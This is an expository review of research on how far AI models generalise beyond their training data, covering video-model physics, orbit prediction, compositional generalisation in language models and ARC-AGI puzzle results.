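They did find part of the same pattern in photographs of faces, using combinations of sex, smiling and hair colour. The collection had more women than men, and the model learned to draw men later than women. The model took longer to learn new combinations that were further from those in the training data. It learned to draw one new combination before it had mastered the training combinations, which they attribute to the imbalance between women and men.

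A large generator can fail in a similar way. When Okawa and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion 2.1 for pandas in unusual colours, it had difficulty and changed the background or lighting instead. It did better with lizards and goldfish. They suggest that its training data showed pandas in only one colour scheme, which is plausible, but they did not check the data.

The new combinations that these models did manage still count as nearly local generalisation on Chollet's scale.

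### Moving and colliding balls

In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) tested whether video models learn physical laws from videos in which, unlike in pictures of shapes, those laws fully determine what happens. They simulated a ball moving at constant velocity, two balls colliding without losing energy, and a ball that starts with a horizontal velocity and falls under gravity. For each kind of event, they trained models with 22 to 310 million weights on 30,000, 300,000 or 3 million short videos. A model received the first three frames of a video, which are enough to work out the velocities, and generated the rest.

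Within the ranges of speed and size used in training, the models were nearly perfect. When trained on the most data, the 310-million-weight model had an average velocity error of 0.012 for the ball moving at constant velocity. Kang and colleagues' method of measuring velocity gives an error of 0.010 even on the simulator's own videos, so there was almost no room for improvement.

Outside those ranges the error was 0.427, about 35 times as large, although the only law to learn is that the ball keeps its velocity. Larger models and more data did not reliably help. For a model with 90 million weights, the error fell from 0.433 to 0.328, then rose to 0.358, as the number of videos increased from 30,000 to 3 million. A model with 456 million weights did no better.

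To find out what the models were doing instead, Kang and colleagues removed parts of the speed range from the training data. After training only on very slow and very fast balls, a model given a ball of medium speed tended to slow it down or speed it up until its motion resembled a training video. The model did much better when the gap was narrower, or when the training data included a few speeds from the middle. With colliding balls, the errors were small for new pairs of speeds inside the convex hull of the training pairs and large outside it. The hull is therefore informative when the coordinates are the quantities in the physical law, but much less so when they are raw pixels.

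Kang and colleagues call this case-based generalisation, meaning that the model imitates the closest training example. In one test, they trained a model on red balls and blue squares. In all 1,400 test cases, it changed blue balls into squares and red squares into balls after the opening frames. In further tests of this kind, colour had the most influence on which example the model imitated, followed by size, speed and then shape.

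Imitation explains some results less well than others. After training on fast balls moving in both directions, a model sometimes made a slow ball reverse direction. Kang and colleagues suggest that the training videos of balls moving the opposite way were the closest match, but a slow ball moving right is closer in velocity to a fast ball moving right than to one moving left.

The models did better on new combinations of objects. Kang and colleagues used a simulator in which a red ball and four other objects fall and collide. They chose the four from eight types, such as jars, bars and fixed balls, which gives 70 combinations. They trained the 456-million-weight model on 6, 30 or 60 of these and tested it on 10 others. People judged whether the generated videos looked physically impossible.

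| Combinations in training | Implausible videos, trained combinations | Implausible videos, new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3% | 67% |
| 30 | 3% | 18% |
| 60 | 2% | 10% |

When trained on all 60 combinations, a model with 90 million weights produced implausible videos 24% of the time on combinations it hadn't seen. When trained on only six, it failed most of the time, even though it had seen every pair of object types interact. Kang and colleagues conclude that variety matters more than the amount of data. Their experiment can't separate the two, because each combination came with 100,000 videos, so adding combinations also raised the total from 0.6 to 6 million. But Sethi and colleagues kept the total number of pictures fixed and also found that variety helped.

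These results show strong local generalisation, some ability to recombine, and failure on the same task when the values are unfamiliar. That is good evidence that a video model trained on a narrow range of values does not learn a law, at least at these sizes, but weaker evidence that video models in general can't learn laws. If every training ball moves at a speed within a certain range, a rule that holds only in that range fits the data as well as Newton's first law does. Kang and colleagues point out that a person who has learned a physical law can easily apply it to new situations, but a person has also spent years watching things move at many speeds.

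### Physics inside the model

Research from 2026 mostly agrees with Kang and colleagues about the output of video models. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) cites a study by Huberman and colleagues as finding that larger video models still fail to extrapolate basic mechanics and imitate the nearest training example. *World Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that video generators learn regularities that go along with physics, such as that objects generally fall and liquids flow, but do not enforce physical laws.

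*The Invisible Hand of Physics* reports, however, that the internal activity of these models contains a clear signal of whether a video is physically plausible, as well as information about physical quantities, even when the models generate videos that break the same physical laws. The models were not trained with a physics-related objective, so they must have learned this from ordinary video.

This makes it harder to say that such models have learned only surface appearance. It does not show that they have learned the laws, because familiarity with how things usually move could produce a signal that distinguishes plausible videos from implausible ones. Researchers can also find information in a network that the network does not use to produce its output. A model that could detect a violation and still generate one would have some of the information it needs without being able to apply it.

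### Tasks without special training

The best case for wider generalisation comes from much larger models. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) tested Veo 3, a video generator made by Google, their employer. Given a picture and a written instruction, Veo 3 generated an eight-second video that began with the picture. The researchers had it outline objects, remove backgrounds, simulate floating and burning, and solve mazes. They report that Google had not trained it specifically for any of the tasks they tested except removing noise. The study examined 18,384 videos across 62 tasks judged by eye and seven that were measured.

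Veo 3 found a legal route through 78% of five-by-five mazes within ten attempts, compared with 14% for Veo 2, which came out a few months earlier. Veo 3 also scored 0.77 at outlining the edges in photographs, compared with 0.90 for the best specialised system. In visual analogies, the model has to apply the change it sees in one object to another. Veo 3 usually succeeded when the change was in colour or size, but with reflections and rotations it did worse than the 33% expected from guessing, which suggests a systematic error.

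Some of these figures overstate how reliably the model succeeds. The maze result counts the best of ten attempts, so a single video is right less often. In the 62 informal tasks, Wiedemer and colleagues took any success in twelve attempts as a sign that the model has the ability, although they treat only a high success rate as reliable. Scores also depended heavily on the wording of the instruction. On a test of completing symmetrical patterns, the best and worst wordings differed by 40 percentage points for familiar shapes and 64 for random patterns. Wiedemer and colleagues reasonably interpret their scores as a lower bound on what the model can do, but this sensitivity to wording also means that the ability is fragile.

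A separate problem is that a language model rewrites the instruction before Veo receives it. Wiedemer and colleagues think this language model probably solved the sudoku puzzles. For mazes, symmetry and robot navigation, they found that another Google language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, could not reliably find the answer from the picture alone, so Veo probably solved those tasks itself. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) raises the same doubt about physics. If the text says that an apple falls, the video may show it falling because of the text, not because the model has learned anything about gravity.

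The novelty of the tasks is the hardest to judge. Examples of a task can be common in the training data even if the model wasn't trained specifically for it, and a huge collection of web videos probably includes animated mazes and drawings that turn into outlines. Wiedemer and colleagues noticed a likely effect of the training data. Veo 3 separated objects from their background better when they asked for a green background than for a white one, and they suggest this is because green screens are widely used in video.

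Even so, Veo 3 did a wide range of visual tasks that its developers had not prepared it for, which comes closer to broad generalisation than any result in the experiments with balls. In a small test modelled on Omniglot, it also recognised unfamiliar characters, produced variations of them and broke them into parts, which is more than a specialised font generator can do. Its failures are poor evidence about current models, since it came out in July 2025 and video models were improving quickly.

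These successes are compatible with the failures Kang and colleagues found. Their models were trained on a narrow range of events and failed just outside it. A model trained on much of the world's video encounters far fewer situations outside its training range, so it could succeed at many more tasks while generalising in the same way. To tell whether a large model generalises differently, researchers would have to test it on situations they know are missing from its training data.

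### Predicting orbits without gravity

Planetary orbits offer another way to test whether a model has found a law, because people could predict them accurately before they understood what caused them. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler described the planets' paths as ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later found the force that produces those ellipses, and his law also applies to problems unrelated to predicting orbits.

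Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million weights on ten million simulated solar systems. The model learned to predict the next positions of the sun and planets from their earlier positions, sampled at regular intervals. On solar systems outside its training data, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the model had an internal version of Newton's mechanics. If it had, it should quickly learn to predict the force on a planet, which is a simple function of masses and distance. They gave it additional training on the true forces for 1% of the positions in our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. After training it further on 10,000 simulated systems, they used a program to search for the formula that best fit its predictions. Newton's law makes the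 force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance. For five samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas, none close to Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which does not include distance. When they gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same method recovered the correct law every time.

The comparison is not entirely fair, because the comparison model received the planets' masses, while the transformer would have had to infer them. The force on a planet is proportional to its mass, yet in a simulation where planets do not affect each other, a planet's path provides very little information about its mass. Some of the transformer's errors may therefore come from missing information. But that would not explain why three of the five formulas leave out distance, which the transformer could work out from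 its input.

A broader test, not limited to force, supports the same conclusion. Vafa and colleagues made 100 small artificial tasks whose answers were simple functions of the masses, relative positions and velocities, and trained the transformer briefly on each. If it had organised what it learned around these quantities, it should have treated orbits with similar values alike, but it often gave similar answers for very different orbits and different answers for similar ones.

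Vafa and colleagues found something comparable with the board game Othello. Networks trained on lists of moves usually predicted a legal next move, but when the researchers trained them further to reconstruct the board, they often produced a wrong board that had the same legal moves as the real one. A network needs to track only enough of the board to predict a legal move, and training doesn't encourage it to track more.

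The orbit model therefore shows excellent local generalisation, to new solar systems of the same kind, but fails to apply what it learned to a closely related task. Broad generalisation would begin roughly with that kind of transfer.

### A reply from Kepler's side

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, argue that the design of the experiment caused much of the failure. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token, so the model started training with no information about which positions were close together. Liu and colleagues found that the trained model had learned only a rough map of space. The best linear prediction of a coordinate from the model's internal representation had an R² of 0.86, and a circular orbit reconstructed this way became a fuzzy cloud. They argue that a model can't compute gravity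 without accurate distances.

This argument is not conclusive by itself. A model that predicts positions so accurately must represent them somehow, and Liu and colleagues concede that it could store the map in a form that a linear probe misses. They therefore trained new transformers that received the coordinates as ordinary numbers. In these models' predictions, small errors built up until planets fell into the sun or flew away, but adding noise to the inputs during training largely fixed this.

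What they could read from the model's internal activity depended on how many earlier positions it received. With up to 100, they could read the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998), but the force less accurately (about 0.9). With just two, they could read the force almost perfectly (0.999), but the ellipse less accurately (about 0.9). They call the first model Keplerian and the second Newtonian. Two positions are enough in principle to predict the next one, because Newton's law determines it from the present position and the one before.

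This is good evidence that a general-purpose transformer can represent a force law, but weaker evidence that it will find one by itself. The researchers chose two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's equation, so they deserve some of the credit, as Chollet's developer-aware measure would require. Models that used more of the past predicted orbits more accurately, because fitting an ellipse copes better with noise. Anyone selecting models only for accuracy would therefore have chosen Kepler's solution.

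The two teams also ran different tests. Liu and colleagues looked for the force inside the network, while Vafa and colleagues tested whether the network could use it for a new task. Vafa and colleagues had warned that many different quantities may be readable from a network, and that reading them does not reveal which one it uses. The reply by Liu and colleagues also used an easier task, because the sun's pull was the same in every simulated system, so the force depended only on the planet's position.

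Liu and colleagues suggest that a Newtonian model would handle situations far outside its training data, but they call this speculation. It would be easy to test. Their training orbits all had an eccentricity (a measure of how stretched an ellipse is) between 0 and 0.8. A comet on an orbit with an eccentricity of 0.95 follows the same law, so a network that had learned the law should predict the comet's path about as well as an ordinary planet's.

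## Can language models combine familiar parts in ways they were never shown?

Someone who knows a rule of language can apply it to new sentences. People who understand "John loves Mary" also understand "Mary loves John", even if they have never heard the second sentence. The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn called this systematicity and argued in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) that neural networks could not explain it. Networks now handle many new combinations of familiar parts. But experiments with controlled training data suggest that they do so reliably only when each part appeared in similar positions during training, and that some apparent successes involve little that is new.

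### Phrase books and grammars

Fodor and Pylyshyn imagine someone who learns English by memorising an enormous phrase book. This person could know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, because they learn each phrase as a separate item. Native speakers have gaps like this in their vocabulary, since knowing the word "cat" doesn't help with "deciduous conifer", but never in their grammar.

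Fodor and Pylyshyn's explanation is that people build sentences from parts. If "John" and "Mary" are the same kind of phrase, anyone who knows how to put "loves" between two such phrases can form both "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John". The parts must also keep their meanings when they move, which is why idioms such as "kick the bucket" are exceptions. They argue that the two corresponding thoughts must also consist of the same parts, because nobody can think that John loves Mary without being able to think that Mary loves John.

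The simplest networks of the 1980s had one unit for each concept. "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" activated the same three units, so the network couldn't represent who loved whom. A designer could add separate units for John as the lover and John as the loved, but nothing would connect the two, and a network might have one without the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that engineers could wire up a network to work like an ordinary computer, which manipulates structured symbols. But they thought the symbols would then explain the systematicity, and the network would just be the hardware.

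The philosopher David Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, replied that this argument would rule out too much, because it would also apply to the brain, which is itself a kind of network, and to networks that work like computers. He thought the mistake was to assume that each concept has a fixed place in the network. In many networks a concept is a pattern of activity across many units, and the pattern can change with the concept's role. One network from 1990 represented "Mary hit John" quite differently from "John hit Mary". Chalmers added that this flexibility makes structured meaning possible but does not guarantee it.

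Symbols don't guarantee systematicity either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* explains that a programmer can write symbolic rules that accept "John loves Mary" and reject "Mary loves John". This seems right, and we still need experiments to find out which kinds of training make a network systematic, and to what degree. The philosopher Robert Hadley distinguished several degrees, including weak systematicity, where a network can handle "Mary loves John" when that sentence was not in its training data, and strong systematicity, where it can do so even if "Mary" was never the subject of any training sentence.

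### Learning to jump twice

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) tested this with SCAN, an artificial language of 13 words. SCAN has 20,910 commands, each with exactly one correct sequence of actions. For example, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" becomes LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK, because "opposite left" means turning left twice before acting.

They trained recurrent networks, which read a command one word at a time and were then the leading design for machine translation. When they held back a random fifth of the commands for testing, the best network got 99.8% of those right. Another network got about 93% right after training on only 4% of the commands. However, these tests were easier than they look, because the networks mostly had to join halves they had already seen. Even with 2% of the commands in training, every test command without "and" or "after"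 also occurred somewhere in the training set, as did each half of the longer commands.

In a harder test, the training data contained "jump" only as a command by itself, along with every combination of "walk", "run" and "look". The networks then had to carry out commands such as "jump twice", and the best of 180 designs got 1.2% right. When Lake and Baroni did the same with "turn left", the best design got 90.3% right. The networks did better on "turn left" because commands such as "walk left" also include turning left. They had therefore seen that action in many output sequences, but had seen JUMP only by itself.

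Lake and Baroni conceded that the networks may have had too little evidence that jumping is the same sort of action as walking, so they added some combined "jump" commands to the training data. Accuracy on the remaining combined commands was 38.3% with eight added and 88.4% with 32. The networks were learning something general, but gradually, whereas one would expect a learner who had grasped the rule for "twice" to apply it to every verb immediately.

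*Jump to better conclusions* (2018) objected that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalisation. According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), Lake and Baroni's own group also criticised the "jump" test and designed new ones. The training data for these included every word in combination with others but left out a particular phrase, such as "jump around right". The networks did considerably better, but the group still concluded that the networks had not learned compositionally.

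### Practice on 100,000 small languages

In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), Lake and Baroni tried to train a network to combine familiar parts in new ways. They first tested people on an invented language with four words for coloured circles and three words that act as functions. "Dax" means a red circle, "wif" a green one and "lug" a blue one. Among the functions, "fep" turns the circle before it into three, "blicket" makes "wif blicket dax" give green, red, green, and "kiki" swaps what comes before it with what comes after. So "wif blicket dax kiki lug" gives blue, green, red, green. Twenty-five people studied 14 examples and then worked out ten new instructions. They got 80.7% right, and 72.5% when the answer was longer than any they had studied.

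The network was a standard transformer with about 1.4 million weights. It trained on 100,000 small languages, each with its own randomly generated rules, a set of worked examples and some new instructions. The meanings of the words changed from one language to the next, so remembering what "dax" meant did not help. The network had to learn to work out meanings from the examples and combine them. Lake and Baroni then fixed its weights and gave it the language that people had learned, which was not among the 100,000.

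The best of ten training runs produced a network that got every instruction right when it gave its most probable answer. When it instead picked answers at random according to their probabilities, it was right 82.4% of the time. This is close to the human rate partly because Lake and Baroni had mixed typical human mistakes into the training data about as often as people made them.

They also used a simpler version of the method on SCAN, shuffling the meanings of words during training. The table gives the accuracy of the same type of network with and without this shuffling.

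| SCAN test | Ordinary training | Training with shuffled meanings |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection of commands | 100% | 99.98% |
| "Jump" seen only alone | 0.7% | 99.8% |
| "Around right" in new combinations | 48.9% | 99.96% |
| "Opposite right" in new combinations | 0% | 99.9% |

The same network design can fail completely or succeed almost completely, so the design doesn't determine whether a network is systematic. Fodor and Pylyshyn were right that a network isn't automatically systematic, but it can become so through training, without anyone building in symbols. A defender of their view could reply that training had turned the network into a symbol processor. These results can't rule that out, because they concern only the network's answers.

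One objection is that Lake and Baroni trained the skill into the network. By Chollet's standard, practice on 100,000 similar languages gives the network a great deal of prior knowledge, much as 220,000 fonts did for the network that completed typefaces. Lake and Baroni largely agree, saying that the method works when a new language resembles the practice languages, even if the particular instruction is unlike the examples given for it. But the network with shuffled meanings got nothing right on SCAN commands that needed longer action sequences than those in training.

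They also point out that children get better at learning words as they grow up, and that people need years of education to learn mathematics and programming. This is a fair reply to the idea that a trained skill doesn't count. But they don't suggest that children learn from thousands of artificial grammars, and people in the experiment needed only 14 examples and what they had picked up from ordinary life.

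GPT-4, which OpenAI released that year, had not had this special training. Devitt reports in New York University's announcement of the study that both the people and the small network outperformed it on the task. Lake and Baroni called their experiments with GPT-4 preliminary. A model from 2023 is also poor evidence about the models of December 2026.

### Counting combinations

Large language models have trained on so much text that a combination which looks new may have occurred in it many times. To address this, *Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) picks k skills at random from a list of N and asks a model to write a piece of text that uses all k. The number of possible selections grows like N^k, so it soon exceeds what any training set could contain.

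A list of 1,000 skills gives about half a million pairs but about 8 trillion sets of five. Ten trillion words of training text, cut into passages of 100 words, would make 100 billion passages. If each passage displayed one set of five skills, the passages would cover little more than 1% of the sets. A model that succeeds with most randomly chosen sets must therefore be producing combinations that its training data did not contain.

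This is a strong argument for novelty, and it doesn't require access to the training data. It gives less evidence of how hard the skills were to combine. If the list included metaphor and statistical argument, a model could use a metaphor in one sentence and a statistic in the next, much as the SCAN networks joined two familiar halves. The test would be harder if the skills had to affect each other.

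### New sequences with old results

A new sequence of steps can also have the same effect as a familiar one. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, studied this by training small transformers to apply several functions in a row to a string of six letters. One function sorts the letters, another keeps only the vowels, and a third returns the most frequent letter. For the string "banana", keeping the vowels, finding the most frequent letter and then sorting gives "a". So does finding the most frequent letter, sorting and then keeping the vowels. The two sequences agree whenever the most frequent letter is a vowel, so a model that has learned one of them has already learned the correct outputs for much of the other.

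Pruthi and colleagues grouped sequences that gave the same output for at least 1% of strings. They then varied how many test sequences came from groups that also appeared in training. Models that wrote only the final answer got 70% right when all the test sequences came from such groups and 4% when none did.

They repeated the experiment with six random substitution tables, each of which replaces every letter with another. Applying these in a different order or combination gives a different overall result, so no test sequence had an equivalent in training. Models that wrote only the final answer learned the training sequences perfectly but got no new sequence right, even when it had just two tables.

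Pruthi and colleagues conclude that many earlier successes of such models may be due to how researchers built the tests. They propose counting a combination as new only if its overall effect is new. This is a better definition than the usual one, which is based only on whether the sequence itself occurred in training, and it would also rule out some apparent successes in larger models. In one experiment, Llama 3-8B, a language model with eight billion weights, had to predict the output of short computer programs. Additional training on other programs that did the same job improved its accuracy a lot, while training on programs that did different jobs barely helped. Real programs differ in many ways, however, and Pruthi and colleagues do not claim that doing the same job explains the whole difference between the two results.

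### Writing out the steps

When Pruthi and colleagues trained models on the same substitution tables to write out the string after each table, the models were nearly perfect on new sequences of two to six tables. None of these sequences had an equivalent in training, so this is good evidence that transformers can recombine parts to do something new. At each step, the model only has to apply one familiar table to a string that is already written out.

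Large language models do something similar when they write out their reasoning before answering, a method known as chain-of-thought. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) reports much less favourable results from models trained from scratch in an artificial environment. Its experiments varied how far test problems differed from the training data in task, length or format. The paper calls step-by-step reasoning "a brittle mirage" because it broke down as problems moved away from that data.

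A second finding by Pruthi and colleagues helps reconcile the two. The models that wrote out their steps did well when each function was about as common at each position in training as in testing. They did steadily worse as the two diverged. Pruthi and colleagues measure the difference as

D_pos = (1/k) Σ_j D_KL(P_test(T_j) ‖ P_train(T_j))

where k is the number of functions in a sequence, T_j is the function at position j, and D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are the same. A function that often comes first in the test but rarely came first in training makes D_pos larger.

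This turns Hadley's distinction into a matter of degree. A high D_pos resembles the case where "Mary" is a subject in the test but was hardly ever one in training. The models were close to perfect at weak systematicity but lost accuracy as the test approached strong systematicity. They also did well only on sequences about as long as those in training. The new combinations were real, so "mirage" is too strong a word for what these models do. But the models needed the functions to appear in positions similar to those in training, which a person who understood the functions would not need.

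Most of these experiments used tiny models. A model trained on trillions of words has seen common words in nearly every position, so it will encounter such gaps much less often. This makes the model more useful, but also makes the weakness harder to detect if it remains.

### Parts that interfere with each other

In SCAN, "twice" does the same thing to every verb, and a command more or less lists the actions to perform. Qi, Ye and Bian (2026) argue in *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?* that such tests leave out much of what makes combining difficult. Their task, TranSGrid, gives a model two six-by-six boards of digits and asks for a sequence of moves that turns the first into the second. A move might shift a row, swap two columns or rotate a small block. Because moves overlap, a later one can partly undo an earlier one. The model has to find the moves itself, and any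 sequence that produces the right board counts as correct.

Qi and colleagues trained seven transformers, with about 1 million to 88 million weights, on 30 million examples of up to nine moves each. The largest solved 79.6% of an ordinary set of unseen problems. On a set built to include many moves that cancel or hide each other's effects, it solved 55.3% overall and 15.8% of the hardest third.

The 15.8% on the hardest problems reflects the difficulty of length as well as of new combinations, because these problems used 9 to 12 moves and most were longer than anything in training. The middle third is a better test of combination because its problems used 5 to 8 moves, well within the training range. The largest model solved 54.3% of them.

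Qi and colleagues then tested two easier versions of the task. In one, the moves hardly interacted, and in the other, the model received all but the last move of a solution. Results on both rose to about the level of the ordinary test. This supports their view that tests like SCAN measure only part of the ability to combine familiar parts. The part these tests leave out is important for general intelligence, because in planning or programming the effect of one step often depends on the others.

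### Whether scale is enough

Early evidence on whether larger models do this better was mixed. *A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023) describes a 2022 study in which Qiu and colleagues tested language models of different sizes on turning new kinds of sentence into structured representations. When they trained the models further, larger ones generally did about as well as smaller ones or worse. When they put examples in the prompt instead, larger models did better than smaller ones, but still worse than smaller models that had been trained further.

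Redhardt, Akram and Schug were more optimistic in their 2025 paper, *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*. Pruthi and colleagues group it with research in which success requires training data that shows each part in each position where it will be needed, and in sufficiently varied combinations. If that grouping is right, the paper supports the claim that ordinary networks can learn to recombine parts as they grow, but not that size makes up for missing variety.

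Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, found that diverse data mattered for image models and that more data alone was not enough, as in the experiments on pictures and videos of simple objects. They also found that diverse data pushes a model to represent a combination as the sum of its parts. *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (2026) reports that a measure of a language model's internal structure predicts how well it will generalise to new combinations, and that encouraging this structure during training improves its results. Fodor and Pylyshyn may therefore have been right that combining depends on representations with parts, though they were wrong to doubt that a network could learn such representations.

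Size does help when the data stay the same. On TranSGrid, the smallest model solved 16.1% of the problems and the largest solved 55.3%. On the hardest third, the score rose from 0.3% to 15.8%, so a model nearly a hundred times larger still left most of those problems unsolved. The effects of size and of more varied training text are difficult to separate in large commercial models, because developers usually increase both together.

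### A rule or a good record

A network that gets 90% of new combinations right may have learned the rule but sometimes make mistakes applying it, or it may have learned many partial patterns that together cover 90% of cases. We can't tell which from the score alone. Even a system that has learned the rule will do worse on longer problems if it makes occasional mistakes. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, it will complete about 90% of ten-step problems and 37% of hundred-step ones.

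In the SCAN test where networks had seen "turn left" only on its own, Lake and Baroni examined a typical run with about 90% accuracy. All 45 kinds of command the network got wrong joined two commands with "and" or "after", and one of the two was always "turn left" or "turn left thrice". The network could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left". This suggests it had not learned the rules, because someone who knew them but was careless would be more likely to get the longer command wrong.

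Fodor and Pylyshyn suggest another way to tell the difference. People fail to understand some very long sentences but do better with more time or with pencil and paper, which suggests that they know the grammar but run out of memory. Lake and Baroni ran a similar test on the SCAN commands that required long action sequences. Some networks stopped too early, so the researchers made them continue until the answer had the right length. The best result rose from 20.8% to 60.2%, so stopping early caused much of the failure but not all of it.

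Letting a model write out its steps is even more like giving a person pencil and paper. In Pruthi and colleagues' experiment, it raised accuracy on new sequences of substitution tables from zero to nearly 100%. But those models had also been trained on written steps, whereas a person handed a pencil needs no new training. The improvement therefore doesn't show that the models trained without written steps had already learned the rule.

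People do not apply rules perfectly either. In the experiment with invented words, they got about a fifth of the answers wrong, and about a quarter of their errors came from treating every word as the name of a single circle. A fair standard for machines would therefore allow failures that depend on how hard a problem is, but not failures that depend on whether a part appeared in that position in training. The small models in these experiments do not meet this standard. The largest model discussed here, Llama 3-8B, has less than a twentieth of the weights that GPT-3 had in 2020, so it remains uncertain whether the strongest current models meet it.

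How much this matters depends on the task. AI systems that prove theorems also combine known methods, but they need only one combination that works, and a computer can check the proof. A model that carries out instructions has to get each one right, often with no check for mistakes.

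## What have the ARC-AGI tests shown about learning new tasks from few examples?

Researchers can't study the strongest current models the way they study small ones, because nobody outside the companies that make them knows exactly what they trained on. Researchers can partly get round this by inventing new tasks and keeping them secret. Chollet did so in 2019 with the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of grid puzzles now known as ARC-AGI-1. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he founded with Mike Knoop, has since released two harder versions. In 2026, AI systems scored above 90% on all three. This is good evidence that they can work out unfamiliar rules from very few examples, but the rules all apply to small, orderly environments made of coloured squares. The scores also depend on how much practice a system has had and on the software around it.

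### A puzzle with three rows

Each puzzle in the first two versions has a few solved examples, typically three, each showing an input grid and its output grid. The solver then has two attempts to produce the exact output for a new input grid. Grids have at most 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colours.

The puzzle below is based on one that Beger, Yi and Mitchell discuss in *PotARCin* (2026), but its colours and positions are invented. A dot is an empty cell, X is grey, and R, Y and G are red, yellow and green.

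```
Example 1            Example 2            Test
. . X    G G G       X . .    R R R       . X .    ? ? ?
. X .    Y Y Y       . . X    G G G       X . .    ? ? ?
X . .    R R R       . . X    G G G       . X .    ? ? ?
```

The position of the grey cell determines the colour of its whole row. A grey cell on the left makes the row red, one in the middle makes it yellow, and one on the right makes it green. The answer is therefore a yellow row, a red row and another yellow row.

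The examples don't strictly determine this rule. One researcher who wrote a program to produce more puzzles of this kind extended the rule to wider grids by dividing each row into three regions. That version fits the original examples, but Beger and colleagues point out that a solver would have little reason to think of it.

Many rules can fit a puzzle's examples, so a solver has to guess which one the author had in mind, and this guess relies heavily on shared assumptions about what is natural.

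In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) call these assumptions core knowledge. They include the idea that objects hold together, basic topology such as the difference between inside and outside, and simple arithmetic with whole numbers. Children typically have this knowledge before age four. The puzzles need no language or facts about the world, so a person and a machine can start with roughly the same relevant knowledge, which Chollet's formula requires for a fair comparison. Developers can also teach a system these basics with a public set of training puzzles.

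The scores that matter come from hidden puzzles. ARC-AGI-2 has 120 "semi-private" puzzles for testing commercial models and 120 private ones for contests. Testing a commercial model means sending the semi-private puzzles to its maker's servers, where they could leak. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the foundation declined to test Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 because the company's data-retention rules would have exposed the hidden puzzles.

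The foundation describes its puzzles as fully solvable by people, meaning that every puzzle can be solved by someone, though one person may not solve them all. Two people tried the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. They scored 97% and 98%, and between them solved every puzzle. For ARC-AGI-2, between two and ten members of the public attempted each puzzle, and the foundation kept only the puzzles that at least two people solved.

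### From brute force to 91%

In 2020, the winner of the first ARC contest solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by trying huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations. Language models did worse for years. GPT-3 scored zero in 2020, and GPT-4o reached 5% in 2024.

Scores jumped in December 2024. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that o3, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering, scored 75.7%, and that a version using about 172 times as much computation scored 87.5%. OpenAI had trained the model on three quarters of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training.

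ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with puzzles that combine several rules or require the solver to work out what a symbol stands for. People take about five minutes on average to solve one, compared with 30 seconds for a puzzle from the first version. The best entry in the 2025 contest scored 24%. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 97.5% on the first version and 90.4% on the second, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

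Contest entries have to run offline on limited hardware, so they usually trail the commercial models. But in December 2026, Yi-Chia Chen's system scored 91.25% on the hidden contest puzzles, according to EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026). Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) adds that three other teams passed the 85% threshold for the grand prize.

### Adapting to a puzzle while solving it

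Chollet explained language models' long failure on ARC-AGI, and o3's sudden success, by whether a system can adapt to a task after training. In his view, an ordinary language model stores millions of small programs and retrieves whichever one matches the prompt. A new puzzle requires the model to combine these programs in a new way on the spot. This is a form of test-time adaptation, in which a system adjusts to a task while solving it. There are three main ways to do this.

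One is to search through possible lines of reasoning. Chollet thought that o3 generated many chains of thought and used some kind of evaluator to choose between them, though he admitted that he was speculating. More attempts did help, as the lower score came from six samples per puzzle and the higher one from 1,024.

Another approach, test-time training, changes the network's weights by training it briefly on the puzzle's examples before it answers. Because each puzzle has only a few examples, developers create more by making changes that preserve the logic, such as swapping red and blue throughout. This method produced the best contest scores in 2024 (53.5% on the first version of ARC-AGI) and 2025.

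A system can also write a program, run it on the examples and revise it when the output is wrong. In the puzzle above, a first attempt might colour the rows green, yellow and red from top to bottom. This reproduces the first example but fails on the second, so the system has to look for another rule for the colours. Chollet and colleagues call this process a refinement loop. One such loop, built by the company Poetiq around Google's Gemini 3 Pro, raised the model's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%.

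The top systems of 2026 combine several methods. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry in which several copies of a language model write and test programs separately, and a further step inspects and revises their solutions. The entry scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2, which Frieder attributes to many complementary design and training choices rather than any single one.

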